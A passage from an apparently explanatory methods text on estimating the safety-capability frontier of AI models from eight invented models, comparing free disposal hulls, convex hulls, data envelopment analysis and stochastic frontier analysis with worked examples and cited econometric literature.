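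The assumption of a constant mean shortfall is probably the hardest to defend. F is alone in its block, so the fit passes through it, and the method places F 5 points below the frontier because E is 5 points better than the average of D and E. Nothing observed near capability 81 supports this. With the three careless models included, the largest residual is C's, at almost 18 points, so the shifted frontier at capability 30 is about 112 on a scale that ends at 100. The careless models are much further from the frontier than A or F, so no single constant fits them all.

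Dominated models therefore matter to this method even though they provide little evidence about the best attainable safety. Removing D from the original eight leaves the hull unchanged but reduces the largest residual to 3 points. The shifted frontier falls from 75 to 73 at capability 81, but rises from 88 to 91 at capability 62 because E no longer shares an average with D.

### How far below the frontier the hull lies

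Suppose that every score is exact and that free disposal holds. Every observed model is then attainable, and so is a less capable model with the same safety. The hull at capability c is the safety of some observed model with at least that capability, so it can't exceed the attainable frontier f(c). It equals f(c) if one of those models has safety f(c). Otherwise it is too low, so the hull is biased downward.

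The bias shrinks slowly as the number of models, n, grows. For the hull to come within ε points of the frontier at capability c, at least one model must have a capability of c or more and a safety above f(c) − ε. If the frontier slopes down, these conditions describe a small triangle just under it, with height ε and width proportional to ε. Halving ε quarters the triangle's area, so an analyst would need about four times as many models to have the same chance of finding one inside. The error is therefore proportional to n^(−1/2).

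Daouia, Florens and Simar (2010), in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory*, give a formula for the average error. When models are about as common right at the frontier as just below it, the error is approximately

0.886/√(nℓ)

where ℓε² is the chance that a single model lands in the triangle. The constant 0.886 is half the square root of π.

An example in *Regularization of Nonparametric Frontier Estimators* (Daouia, Florens and Simar, 2009) translates directly to safety and capability. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 100, the frontier is a straight line from safety 100 at capability 0 to safety 0 at capability 100, and models are scattered evenly over the triangle below it. With each axis rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ℓ equals 1, and the formula gives an average error of 0.31 for eight models, or 31 points of safety. The formula is meant for large samples, but an exact calculation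 at the left edge of the plot gives 30 points. With 32 models the error would be about 16 points, and reducing it to 5 would take more than 300 models.

Assuming an even scatter is too pessimistic for most real sets of models, since developers don't choose safety levels at random. But even if all the models were within 20 points of the same frontier, the average error at the left edge for eight models would be about 19 points, as large as the whole drop from E to F. The n^(−1/2) rate therefore gives little reassurance at n = 8, where the hull is better read as a lower bound on the frontier than as an estimate of it.

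The error also varies along the curve and is likely to be largest just to the right of a corner. The hull drops from 88 at capability 62 to 70 at capability 63 only because the next more capable model is F. A developer who can reach 88 at capability 62 can almost certainly do better than 70 at 63.

The error shrinks more slowly when there are more variables. Simar and Wilson give the general rate as n^(−1/(p+q)) for p inputs and q outputs. With capability and three separate safety scores, the error shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many models, or 128 instead of eight. This is another reason to plot each safety quality separately against capability.

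The rate is also slower if few developers come close to the frontier. In the two-variable case, if the density of models near the frontier is proportional to their distance from it, the rate in the 2010 paper becomes n^(−1/3), and halving the error takes eight times as many models. A small set of models isn't enough to tell which case applies. In their 2009 paper, Daouia and colleagues describe one standard estimator of how quickly the density falls near the frontier as disappointing for samples below about 1,000, and another as only slightly better.

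### One lucky score

All of this theory assumes exact scores. When scores are measured with error, a single lucky result can lift a long stretch of the hull above the frontier.

Suppose H, which passed 132 of its 200 items, had drawn slightly easier ones and passed 144. Its safety score would be 72 instead of 66, a change of less than two standard errors. H would then dominate F, and the hull would be 72 from just above capability 62 to 90. This change in one model's score would raise the estimate by 6 points at capability 90 and by 2 points at capability 72, even though H is 18 points more capable than the latter. A similar gain for G would have no effect, since it would raise G's score only to 66, which equals H's actual score.

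Daouia and Gijbels prove in *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling* that one bad observation can move the hull arbitrarily far. The cap of 100 on safety scores limits the damage, but a typo that records H's safety as 96 instead of 66 would still make H dominate all seven other models and turn the hull into a flat line at 96. One response is to use a partial frontier, which deliberately passes below some of the highest observations.

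A score that is too low by chance tends to move the hull less than one that is too high. If D had scored 70 instead of 78, the hull would be the same, because E already sets the level there. If E had scored 80 instead of 88, the hull would fall, but only to 80 between C and E. A low score matters only when it belongs to an undominated model, and even then the next-best model limits the fall, whereas a high score can raise the hull as far as 100. Noise therefore tends to push the hull up, while the shortage of models holds it down. With eight models, we can't tell from the hull alone which error is larger.

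## Convex hulls and data envelopment analysis

The free disposal hull falls 18 points just after capability 62 because it does not interpolate between E and F. The upper convex hull replaces the staircase with straight lines between the outermost models. It is the lowest concave curve that no observed model lies above. On a concave frontier that slopes down, each extra point of capability reduces safety by at least as much as the one before. Concavity is a stronger assumption than free disposal, and whether it is reasonable depends largely on whether a mixture of two models counts as attainable.

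### Constructing the upper convex hull

An analyst can build the hull from the undominated models by comparing the slopes between neighbours.

| Segment | Change in capability | Change in safety | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | +18 | −3 | −0.17 |
| C to E | +14 | −3 | −0.21 |
| E to F | +19 | −18 | −0.95 |
| F to H | +9 | −4 | −0.44 |

On a concave curve, the slopes can only get steeper from left to right. The slope from F to H is shallower than the one from E to F, so F sits in a dent. Removing F and joining E to H gives a slope of −22/28 = −0.79. This is steeper than the slope from C to E, so no dents remain, and the hull's corners (vertices) are A, C, E and H. In a larger set, removing one model can leave its left-hand neighbour in a dent, so the analyst has to recheck the models to the left after each removal.

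At capability 81, the line from E to H has a safety of 88 − 19 × 22/28 = 73.1. F scored 70, so it lies 3.1 points below the convex hull even though no model dominates it.

Small differences in score can change which models are vertices. The line from A to E passes through 90.6 at capability 48, where C scored 91. If C had passed 181 items instead of 182, its score would have been 90.5, which is below the line, and it would not have been a vertex. F would have been a vertex if it had passed 147 items instead of 140, a change of about one standard error.

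The hull also shows which models a buyer could prefer on a weighted score. Suppose a buyer values one point of safety as much as w points of capability and picks the model with the highest c + w·s. The buyer picks H if w is below 1.27, E if it is between 1.27 and 4.67, C if it is between 4.67 and 6, and A if it is above 6, but never F. *A graphical analysis of cost-sensitive regression problems* (Hernández-Orallo, 2012) uses the same geometry to choose between prediction models. It plots each model's total over-estimation against its total under-estimation and slides a line of constant weighted error across the plot until it touches a model. In one example with three models, under-estimates count four times as much as over-estimates, and the line first touches the model with the largest average error.

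This use of the hull assumes a buyer with constant weights, but it doesn't require anyone to mix models. F still matters to buyers with a hard requirement. For example, a buyer who needs a capability of at least 75 and wants the safest model available should choose F.

### Mixing two models

The usual argument for convexity is that a developer can combine two models at random. Suppose a service sends each query to H with probability 0.36 and to E otherwise. If both scores are pass rates, the service's expected scores are

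capability: 0.64 × 62 + 0.36 × 90 = 72.1

safety: 0.64 × 88 + 0.36 × 66 = 80.1

Other shares produce the other points on the line from E to H. A service that sends 68% of queries to H matches F's capability and scores three points higher on safety.

*Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for error and cost in a system where a small model can pass queries to a larger one, under rules that determine when. If the developer can choose between rules at random, the attainable pairs of error and cost fill the convex hull of the pairs that fixed rules can reach. The proof needs only the linearity of expectation, which means that the average error and cost of a random choice between rules are the weighted averages of the rules' errors and costs.

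Their experiments include a rule that passes each query to the larger model with probability 0.5, which serves as a check on the argument. The table compares the rule's results with the midpoint between the two models, Gemma3-1B and Gemma3-4B, on four classification tasks.

| Task | Accuracy, small model | Accuracy, large model | Midpoint | Accuracy, random half | F1 midpoint | F1, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
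| SST-2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AG News | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Emotion | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Fake News | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Accuracy was within 0.01 of the midpoint on every task, but the F1 score was 0.05 above the midpoint on Fake News. F1 combines two kinds of error in a ratio, so it doesn't have to average the way a pass rate does.

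A sensible router can do better than a random one. When Charalampakos and colleagues sent the large model only the queries on which the small model had low confidence, accuracy on SST-2 was 0.90 and the system saved 82% of the cost of using the large model for every query. Random routing reached 0.87 and saved 48%. Similarly, a service that sent suspicious requests to E and difficult technical ones to H might well score above the line between them. For systems scored by pass rates, the convex hull is therefore closer to a lower bound on achievable performance than an upper bound.

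Other fields use the same argument. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) plotted the accuracy of coding agents against their cost on 164 problems. They required the frontier to be convex because a developer can always build an agent that calls agent A with some probability and agent B otherwise. As a result, GPT-4 without any agent software was not on their frontier. The argument is convincing for cost because someone who runs an agent thousands of times pays the total bill and has little reason to care which calls were expensive.

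Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proves a similar theorem for the trade-off between a predictor's usefulness and its fairness. Without random mixing, the frontier need not be concave. With it, the frontier is the smallest concave curve on or above the unmixed one, and mixing two predictors is enough to reach any point on it or come arbitrarily close. Xu measures both usefulness and fairness by the information that predictions carry, and the theorem assumes that the random choice of predictor is revealed along with the prediction. Hiding that choice from an observer can change the mixture's scores, so they may no longer be a weighted average of the two predictors' scores.

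### What a mixture cannot do

A mixture of E and H is a system rather than a single model, so the line between them gives little evidence about whether a developer could train one model with capability 72 and safety 80. If the developer publishes both models' weights, a user who wants H can run it alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) draws the distinction for a low-compute detector backed up by a language model. The vertices of its hull are systems with fixed thresholds, while reaching a point on an edge may require randomisation.

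In the proof by Charalampakos and colleagues, a single random draw decides which rule handles all the queries. Such a system has an expected safety of 80, but its actual safety is either 88 or 66, depending on the draw. Drawing again for every query brings the actual average close to 80, but it gives persistent users more chances to reach the weaker model.

With 36% of queries going to H, a user who makes the same request five times has a 1 − 0.64⁵ = 0.89 chance of reaching H at least once. Suppose that each model always responds to a given request in the same way, and that H passes only items that E also passes. Both models are then safe on 66% of the items, only E is safe on another 22%, and neither is safe on the remaining 12%. If one unsafe answer in five tries counts as a failure, the mixture scores 66 + 0.11 × 22 = 68, well below the 80 on the line and barely above H's own score. For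 a persistent attacker, who will probably also get at least one answer from the more capable model, the mixture is almost as capable and almost as unsafe as H.

This is a serious problem for tests of jailbreaks or dangerous assistance, where a single success may cause harm. It matters less for frequent minor failures, such as needlessly rude answers, where the average is roughly what a developer cares about.

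A mixture can also score above the line. Suppose an analyst defines safety as the lower of the pass rates on two categories of harm, and that E scores 96 and 80 while H scores 56 and 76. Their safety scores are 80 and 56, and the midpoint is 68. An equal mixture scores 76 and 78, so its safety score is 76. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) proves a general version for decisions that trade performance against fairness, where performance averages linearly under mixing but the change in the fairness score depends on the curvature of the fairness measure. An analyst therefore needs to check how the safety measure behaves under mixing before joining two models with a straight line.

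### The choice of scale

Changing the zero point or the unit of either axis leaves the same models on the convex hull, because straight lines stay straight. Stretching only part of an axis can change which models are its vertices, even if the models stay in the same order. If the order stays the same, stretching does not change which models are on the frontier of the free disposal hull.

Log-odds are a common example, since item response models report ability on a scale of this kind. On this scale, the safety scores of A, C and E are 2.75, 2.31 and 1.99. The line from A to E passes through 2.32 at capability 48, just above C, so C is no longer on the hull. F stays below the line from E to H. It is 68% of the way from E to H in capability and 82% of the way down in safety, so any capability scale that placed it more than about 82% of the way across would make it a vertex of the hull.

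The mixing argument is a reason to prefer pass rates over log-odds, because a mixture's pass rate is the weighted average of its components' pass rates. An equal mixture of E and H has a safety of 77, but the midpoint of their log-odds corresponds to 79, so a straight line drawn in log-odds would overstate the mixture's safety by two points.

Elo ratings, which predict how often one player or model beats another, are worse because a mixture may not have a single rating. A 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of the time. Against an opponent rated 1400, models rated 1000 and 1400 win 9% and 50% of the time, so an equal mixture of the two wins 30% and performs like a model rated 1249. Against an opponent rated 1000, the same mixture wins 70% and performs like a model rated 1151. An analyst who has only Elo scores for capability can still compute a convex hull, but can't justify it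 by mixing models.

### The linear program

Data envelopment analysis (DEA) serves the same purpose as the convex hull when there are too many measures to plot. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes made the method popular in 1978 by turning Farrell's comparison with best practice into a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear goal and linear constraints. For each producer, the program finds the weighted combination of observed producers that gives the most demanding comparison.

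The version needed here takes capability and safety as outputs and gives every model the same input of 1. For a model with scores c₀ and s₀, the program chooses a weight λⱼ for each observed model j and an expansion factor φ:

maximise φ

subject to

Σⱼ λⱼcⱼ ≥ φc₀

Σⱼ λⱼsⱼ ≥ φs₀

Σⱼ λⱼ ≤ 1, and every λⱼ ≥ 0.

The weights define a benchmark, a mixture of observed models. The factor φ is the largest number by which the analyst could multiply both of the model's scores without exceeding the benchmark on either. If φ is 1, no mixture beats the model by the same proportion on both scores. Economists call this an output-oriented program because it holds the input fixed and expands the outputs.

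For F, the solution is λ_E = 0.255 and λ_H = 0.745, with φ = 1.023. The benchmark has a capability of 0.255 × 62 + 0.745 × 90 = 82.9 and a safety of 0.255 × 88 + 0.745 × 66 = 71.6. Both are 2.3% higher than F's scores of 81 and 70.

DEA users normally have to decide how output responds to a larger input. The 1978 program assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles every output. Banker, Charnes and Cooper relaxed this assumption in 1984 by requiring the weights to sum to 1. When all models have the same amount of a single input, each model gets the same φ from both programs, because the constant-returns program already limits the weights to a total of at most 1 and a smaller total would only lower the benchmark's scores.

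They also give the same frontier as the convex hull. *Kolm-Pollack Form, Translation Homotheticity and Tropical Limit of Production Technologies* (2024) defines the standard DEA set as the convex hull of the observations combined with free disposal. In the program, the weights form the convex hull, and the "≥" signs allow free disposal because a benchmark may exceed the required values. For the eight models, the frontier is flat at 94 up to A, follows straight lines through C and E to H, and then drops vertically at capability 90.

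The free disposal hull comes from the same program, except that every weight must be 0 or 1. *Robust Nonparametric Partial Frontier Input Distance Function Estimates* (Zhao, Kerstens and Ren, 2026) shows this for programs that reduce inputs. Because the weights also sum to 1, the benchmark must be a single observed model. No single model beats F on both scores, so F's φ becomes 1.

### Expansion factors and vertical gaps

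The table compares the DEA results with the vertical distances to both hulls. A, C, E and H have a factor of 1 and no gap.

| Model | Gap to free disposal hull | Gap to convex hull | Expansion factor φ | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6.0 | 7.0 | 1.076 | 16% A, 84% C |
| D | 10.0 | 11.5 | 1.128 | almost entirely E |
| F | 0 | 3.1 | 1.023 | 25% E, 75% H |
| G | 6.0 | 9.9 | 1.059 | H |

G has a larger vertical distance to the convex hull than B, but B has the larger expansion factor. Simar and Wilson (2026) describe efficiency as a unit's distance from the frontier in a selected direction, and these two measures use different directions. The vertical distance is the increase in safety a model needs to reach the hull with its capability fixed. The expansion factor is the number by which both its safety and capability must be multiplied to reach the hull, which moves the model along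 a line from the origin.

φ can miss part of a model's shortfall, as it does for G. Multiplying G's scores by 1.059 gives a capability of 90 and a safety of 63.5. The expansion stops there because no observed model has a capability above 90, but H has the same capability and a safety of 66. The remaining 2.5 points are called slack. A model with capability 90 and safety 60 would have a factor of exactly 1, although H dominates it. DEA software therefore usually solves another program to find the largest slack, and an analyst should count a model as efficient only if φ is 1 and the slack is zero.

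Expansion factors also depend on where the capability scale starts. Adding 100 to every capability score doesn't change the vertices or the vertical gaps, but D's factor falls from 1.128 to 1.078. Since a capability index often has no natural zero, the factor is hard to interpret. Standard DEA also requires non-negative data, and some indices have negative values, such as the principal component scores that Ren and colleagues reported.

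The vertical gap is usually the better measure of how much safer a model could be at its own capability. Replacing φc₀ with c₀ and φs₀ with s₀ + t in the program, then maximising t, gives this gap. For F, it is 3.1 points, as before.

### Several safety measures at once

DEA is most useful when an analyst wants to keep several safety measures separate. Each extra measure adds a constraint to the program, and the analyst does not have to decide in advance how to weight truthfulness against jailbreak resistance.

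The drawback of this freedom is easiest to see in an equivalent form of the program, which chooses weights for the measures instead of the models. It gives each model the weights that maximize its weighted score, provided that no model scores above 1 with those weights. The best weights for F count one point of safety as much as 1.27 points of capability. F then scores 0.978, which is 1/φ, while E and H both score 1. For A, the program can put all the weight on safety, where A ranks first, so A scores 1 regardless of its capability. A would score 0.86 with F's weights and 0.33 with all the weight on capability.

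Any model that comes first on even one measure therefore counts as efficient. If the analyst adds a truthfulness test on which D scores 80 and the next-best model scores 79, only a mixture consisting entirely of D can match D's score. D's factor then falls from 1.128, the worst in the set, to 1, the best possible.

With more measures, a model has more ways to come first or to have an unusual combination of scores. If eight models had unrelated scores, an average of 2.7 would be undominated on two measures, 4.5 on three, 5.8 on four and 6.7 on five. DEA would count somewhat fewer as efficient, since it also excludes models like F, but that number would rise similarly. Real safety tests often correlate weakly or even negatively with one another, so adding them can have much the same effect.

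Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis*, cite a rule of thumb that there should be at least twice as many units as inputs and outputs combined. Eight models would allow four variables: the constant input, capability and two safety measures. The rule seems lenient, since over half of eight models with random scores would be undominated on three measures. An analyst with so few models can combine closely related safety measures before running DEA.

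Another approach, cross-efficiency, scores each model with the weights chosen for every model and averages the results. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) used it to compare the environmental efficiency of language models, with energy, water and carbon measures as inputs and a benchmark index as the output. It avoided standard DEA because scoring each model with its own best weights can inflate the score. Cross-efficiency would keep A's score from depending on safety alone. But the average depends on which other models are in the set. A vertex such as E can also have many equally favourable sets of weights, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing among them.

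### DEA applied to language models

Zhou and colleagues believed their 2022 study was the first to use DEA to assess the trade-off between a language model's resources and its performance. The models are now only of historical interest, but the results show how much the assumptions can matter when inputs differ. The study compared 24 versions of 14 models, some of which had several training settings. The inputs were training time and the logarithm of the number of trainable parameters, and the outputs were speed and the average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

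Under constant returns to scale, only two versions were efficient. Both were simple word-based models, and one had a GLUE score of just 0.408. The best version of RoBERTa-base, which had the highest GLUE score (0.830), had an efficiency score of 0.501 under constant returns but was rated fully efficient under variable returns, with a score of 1.000. Four other versions also scored 1.000 under variable returns but were not efficient, because they had slack.

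Zhou and colleagues used the logarithm of the parameter count because the raw counts differed so much that they mainly separated simple models from neural ones. This choice of scale is reasonable, but it affects the frontier as described above.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) applied the constant-returns version to the price and quality of 318 models and found only two on the frontier, both from the company Liquid and priced at $0.01 per million tokens. Mean efficiency was 0.087, and models from Anthropic averaged 0.04. The paper attributes the low scores of closed-source companies to premium pricing rather than worse technology, but the assumption of constant returns also lowers their scores a great deal. A model that costs $1 needs a quality score 100 times as high as one that costs $0.01 to be equally efficient, which is hardly possible on a bounded scale.

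### Accuracy when the frontier is concave

If the attainable frontier is concave and every score is exact, the convex hull never lies above the frontier, because any point on a line between two attainable points is on or below it. The convex hull can still lie below the frontier, but never by more than the free disposal hull does.

The error shrinks faster under constant returns than under variable returns as the number of models, n, grows. For p inputs and q outputs, *Asymptotic distribution of conical-hull estimators of directional edges* (Park, Jeong and Simar, 2010) gives error rates of n^(−2/(p+q)) under constant returns and n^(−2/(p+q+1)) under variable returns. With one input and two outputs, the constant-returns rate is n^(−2/3). The variable-returns rate is the same if we leave out the input, which doesn't vary here.

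The proof balances two errors over the range within a distance h of the capability level of interest. A straight line across this range misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to h². The best models in the range fall short of the frontier by an amount proportional to 1/(nh), because the number of models in the range is proportional to nh. Both errors shrink at the same rate, n^(−2/3), when h is proportional to n^(−1/3).

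Halving the error then takes about 2.8 times as many models, compared with four times for the free disposal hull. An analyst starting with eight models would need 23 for DEA or 32 for the free disposal hull. With capability and three safety measures, DEA's rate falls to n^(−2/5), and halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many models, which raises the total from eight to 45. Extra measures slow DEA less than the free disposal hull, which would need 128 models, but DEA still needs far more models than most analysts have.

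These rates assume a smooth frontier, independent models and a reasonable number of models close to the frontier. They are also asymptotic, and omit constants that could matter more than the rate at n = 8. With eight models, n^(−1/3) is 0.5, so the "nearby" stretch in the proof could cover half the capability axis. The theory gives a reason to prefer the convex hull when the frontier is concave, but no estimate of the hull's accuracy for a particular small set of models.

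### Bias when the frontier is not concave

If the frontier isn't concave, the hull can be too high, and adding more models won't fix this. As the set grows, the hull approaches the lowest concave curve above the frontier instead of the frontier itself. For example, if E, F and H are all exactly on the attainable frontier for single models, the hull will overstate safety at capability 81 by at least 3.1 points, however many other models developers release.

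The error can be much larger near a sudden drop. Suppose attainable safety is 90 up to capability 65 and 70 from 65 to 100, perhaps because models above 65 can understand a new kind of disguised request. With enough models, the hull would be a straight line from 90 at capability 65 to 70 at capability 100. At capability 66, it would give a safety of about 89 when the true value is 70.

Bounded test scores are another reason to expect some departure from concavity. A pass rate can't fall below zero, so a steep decline has to level off unless the capability range ends first. A frontier shaped like a falling S-curve would be concave in its upper half and convex in its lower half. Most of the eight models score well above 50%, but the shallow slope from F to H could still reflect levelling off, or it could reflect a shortfall or an unlucky score for F.

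### Testing for convexity

Economists have debated convexity for decades, but many users of DEA assume it without explicitly defending it. Kneip, Simar and Wilson (2013), in *Testing Hypotheses in Nonparametric Models of Production*, point out that practitioners use DEA far more often than the free disposal hull, and so assume convexity at least implicitly. Zhao and colleagues give several reasons why production may not be convex, including equipment that a firm can't divide and output that rises more than proportionally with input. They also cite an argument that convexity requires producers to split time freely between two processes, which they can't do if switching takes time to set up. Sending queries to two models takes little setup time, so the mixing argument for convexity is probably stronger for an AI service than for many factories.

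Kneip, Simar and Wilson later published a test that compares average efficiency under the two hulls. If production is convex, both averages estimate the same quantity. The test randomly splits the sample in half, estimates one average from each half, corrects both for bias and checks whether the difference is too large to be due to chance. Since the result can depend on the split, a later version repeats the process over many splits and uses simulated samples to judge the combined result.

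Zhao and colleagues applied this version to American power plants in each year from 1986 to 1998, with 100 random splits a year. There were 82 plants in most years. The average efficiencies were about 0.80 with convexity and 0.94 without it, but the test rejected convexity in only four of the 13 years at the 10% level. The free disposal hull converges more slowly, so some of the difference would be expected even if production were convex.

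Zhao and colleagues also tested convexity using partial frontiers. They rejected it in all 13 years with one type of partial frontier and in most years with another, which they take as strong evidence against convexity. The comparison may reject convexity too often, though, because a unit's efficiency under the convex estimate can't exceed its efficiency under the nonconvex one, whatever the true shape of the frontier.

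In the other studies they list, researchers rejected convexity for American and Chinese banks, American municipalities and Swedish district courts, but not for 104 German universities or a set of dairy farms. Failing to reject convexity is weak evidence for it, particularly in a small sample.

Splitting eight models would leave four in each half, far too few for a useful test. An analyst has to justify convexity from the intended use instead. Convexity is reasonable for a service that can route queries between models and for which average pass rates are what matter. The free disposal hull is the safer default for a developer who plans to release a single model or who worries about attackers with unlimited retries, and in that case F belongs on the frontier.

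## Stochastic frontier analysis

Hulls treat every score as exact, so a single lucky result can raise them. Stochastic frontier analysis (SFA) fits a curve to all the models and uses the pattern of scatter around it to estimate how much is noise and how much is shortfall from the frontier. SFA requires stronger assumptions than a hull, and with eight models its estimates depend heavily on those assumptions.

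### The model

Aigner and colleagues assign a distribution to each random term in the equation sᵢ = f(cᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ. The noise v is normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σᵥ. The shortfall u is half-normal, the absolute value of a normal draw with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ, so small shortfalls are more common than large ones. The shortfall has mean √(2/π)σᵤ, or about 0.80σᵤ, and variance (1 − 2/π)σᵤ², or about 0.36σᵤ². The two terms are independent of each other and of capability. The simplest choice for f is a straight line.

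Under these assumptions, ordinary least squares gets the slope right on average, but the fitted line is too low because it passes through the average model, which lies 0.80σᵤ below the frontier. The analyst therefore only needs to estimate σᵤ and raise the line by 0.80σᵤ.

The size of the scatter can't settle this alone. The variance of the residuals is σᵥ² + 0.36σᵤ², and many combinations of noise and shortfall give the same total. SFA gets a second equation from the shape of the scatter. Noise pushes scores up as often as down. Shortfall only pushes them down, and occasionally a long way, so it leaves many models slightly above the regression line and a few far below it. The third moment m₃, which is the average of the cubed residuals, measures this lopsidedness. Symmetric noise adds nothing to it on average, and half-normal shortfall makes it negative:

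m₃ = −√(2/π)(4/π − 1)σᵤ³

Solving for σᵤ gives the moment estimator:

σᵤ³ = −m₃/(√(2/π)(4/π − 1)) = −m₃/0.218

For example, a third moment of −27 gives a σᵤ of about 5, so the analyst would raise the line by 4 points.

Most applied work uses maximum likelihood, which picks the line, σᵤ and σᵥ together so as to make the observed scores as probable as possible. If ε = v − u is a model's distance above the frontier, its probability density is

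(2/σ) φ(ε/σ) Φ(−λε/σ)

where σ² = σᵤ² + σᵥ², λ = σᵤ/σᵥ, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. The last factor makes points above the frontier less probable than points the same distance below it. If there is no shortfall, λ is zero, the factor is always ½ and the whole expression is an ordinary normal density.

The method's inventors found in simulations that the intercept and λ were hard to estimate even with 100 observations. When they applied the method to the primary metals industry in 28 American states, shortfall accounted for less than half a percent of the residual variance, and the frontier was almost the same as the least-squares line.

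### No estimated shortfall among the eight models

Least squares on the invented models gives s = 110.96 − 0.519c.

| Model | Safety | Regression line | Residual | Residual cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 95.4 | −1.4 | −3 |
| B | 85 | 89.2 | −4.2 | −73 |
| C | 91 | 86.1 | +4.9 | +120 |
| D | 78 | 82.4 | −4.4 | −87 |
| E | 88 | 78.8 | +9.2 | +777 |
| F | 70 | 69.0 | +1.0 | +1 |
| G | 60 | 66.9 | −6.9 | −325 |
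| H | 66 | 64.3 | +1.7 | +5 |

The cubes add up to 415, so the third moment is +51.9. It has the wrong sign entirely because of E, since the cubes of the other seven add up to −362. The moment estimator gives σᵤ = −6.2, but a standard deviation cannot be negative.

Economists call this problem wrong skewness, and maximum likelihood doesn't avoid it. *Wrong Skewness and Finite Sample Correction in the Normal-Half Normal Stochastic Frontier* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2020) recounts Waldman's 1982 proof that when the skewness is wrong, the least-squares line with zero shortfall is a local maximum of the likelihood. For the eight models, that line is also the global maximum. Standard SFA therefore estimates zero shortfall for every model and puts the frontier through the middle of the data, with C, E, F and H above it. Its estimate of the frontier at capability 72 is a safety of 73.6.

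The evidence for this answer is very weak. An analyst can also fit the opposite extreme, in which there is no noise and the whole distance to the frontier is half-normal shortfall. The best such line passes through E, which puts the frontier at 88 rather than 79 for E's capability. The scores are only about 1.5 times as probable under the first account as under the second.

Small changes in E's score can reverse the result. If E had scored 84 instead of 88, a difference of less than two standard errors, the third moment would be −1.3, σᵤ would be 1.8, and the moment estimator would put the frontier 1.5 points above the regression line. At 84.5, which is one more item passed than at 84, the third moment would have the wrong sign again.

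Maximum likelihood is even less stable here. With E at 84, the likelihood is highest when σᵥ is zero and the frontier is 5.7 points above the regression line. A program that starts from the moment estimate may well stop at a lower peak near it. A four-point change in one score moves the best fit from one where all the scatter is noise to one where it is all shortfall.

Eight models are too few to estimate skewness reliably. Their residuals have a skewness of +0.42, calculated as m₃ divided by the residual variance to the power 1.5. Cai and colleagues show that the half-normal model allows only values between 0 and about −1, however large the shortfalls are. The skewness of eight draws from a normal distribution has a standard error of about 0.6, so the estimate can easily be positive even when shortfall accounts for most of the scatter.

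### Corrected least squares

A simpler way to place the frontier is to shift the regression line up by the largest residual, as with the isotonic fit. This method is called corrected least squares, although some economists use that name for the moment-based shift. E has the largest residual, 9.2 points, so the shifted line is s = 120.2 − 0.519c, which gives a safety of 82.8 at capability 72.

Corrected least squares always produces a frontier, whichever way the residuals are skewed, but it rests on the same assumptions about E as the isotonic shift. If E had scored 84, the frontier would have been 4 points lower at every capability level. The largest residual also tends to include more luck as the number of models grows, because each model is another chance for an unusually easy draw of items. The line is also too high on the left, where it gives a safety of 104.6 at A's capability.

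Standard SFA and corrected least squares have the same slope and differ only in how far they raise the line. SFA treats E's lead as entirely noise, while corrected least squares attributes all of it to E's developer.

### How often the skewness is wrong

In *Estimation and Inference in Cross-Sectional, Stochastic Frontier Models*, Simar and Wilson (2005) drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes from a population in which the standard model was exactly true. The table shows the percentage of samples at each size with the wrong skewness.

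| Sample size | σᵤ² half of σᵥ² | Equal | Twice | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46.4 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 40.5 | 30.1 | 14.2 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 22.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When σᵤ² and σᵥ² are equal, almost a third of samples of 100 observations have the wrong skewness. The variance of the shortfall itself is only 0.36σᵤ², so it then makes up about 27% of the total variance. The smallest samples in the table have 25 observations, and the problem is presumably worse with eight.

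Tests for shortfall are not much help in small samples either. The usual one, the Wald test, divides the estimated share of shortfall by its standard error. In samples of 100 with no shortfall, a common version of this test at the 5% level detected shortfall in 21% of cases. A likelihood-ratio test did so in only 6%, but it detected real shortfall just 14% of the time when the variances were equal. Failing to find shortfall among eight models is therefore almost no evidence that there is none.

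Real data often have the wrong skewness too. *The wrong skewness problem in stochastic frontier analysis* (Papadopoulos and Parmeter, 2023) cites a 1992 book that found it in 27% of 1,318 industry samples from five countries. However, a later review of 117 published studies found no cases. Papadopoulos and Parmeter conclude that researchers have been abandoning such samples, which is probably right, since chance alone should have produced a few. Published frontiers for AI models may be selected in the same way.

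### What to do about it

Simar and Wilson advise against changing the model just because the skewness has the wrong sign, since this often happens even when the model is correct. An analyst who keeps changing the specification until the sign is right will get biased estimates and misleading standard errors. They recommend collecting more data instead, which is good advice for a survey of firms but usually isn't possible when comparing frontier AI models, because there are so few of them.

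Papadopoulos and Parmeter partly disagree. They think wrong skewness may be evidence that the statistical model is wrong, and that researchers should consider whether the shortfalls are really skewed the other way. In a heavily regulated market, for example, most firms may be quite inefficient and only a few close to the frontier. AI developers could be in a similar position if a few of them do most of the careful safety work. A half-normal distribution would instead put most AI models close to the frontier.

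They argue, less convincingly, that if chance produces the wrong sign 20% of the time, an observed sign has an 80% probability of matching the sign in the population. But the 20% is calculated assuming that the standard model is true. The probability that the model is true after seeing the wrong sign also depends on how plausible it and its rivals were beforehand.

Their simulations suggest a more ordinary cause. In samples of 25 with equal variances, the noise happened to be skewed upwards in 74% of the cases where the skewness came out wrong. In the invented set, the equivalent would be a lucky draw of items for E.

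Researchers have proposed several remedies that keep SFA usable:

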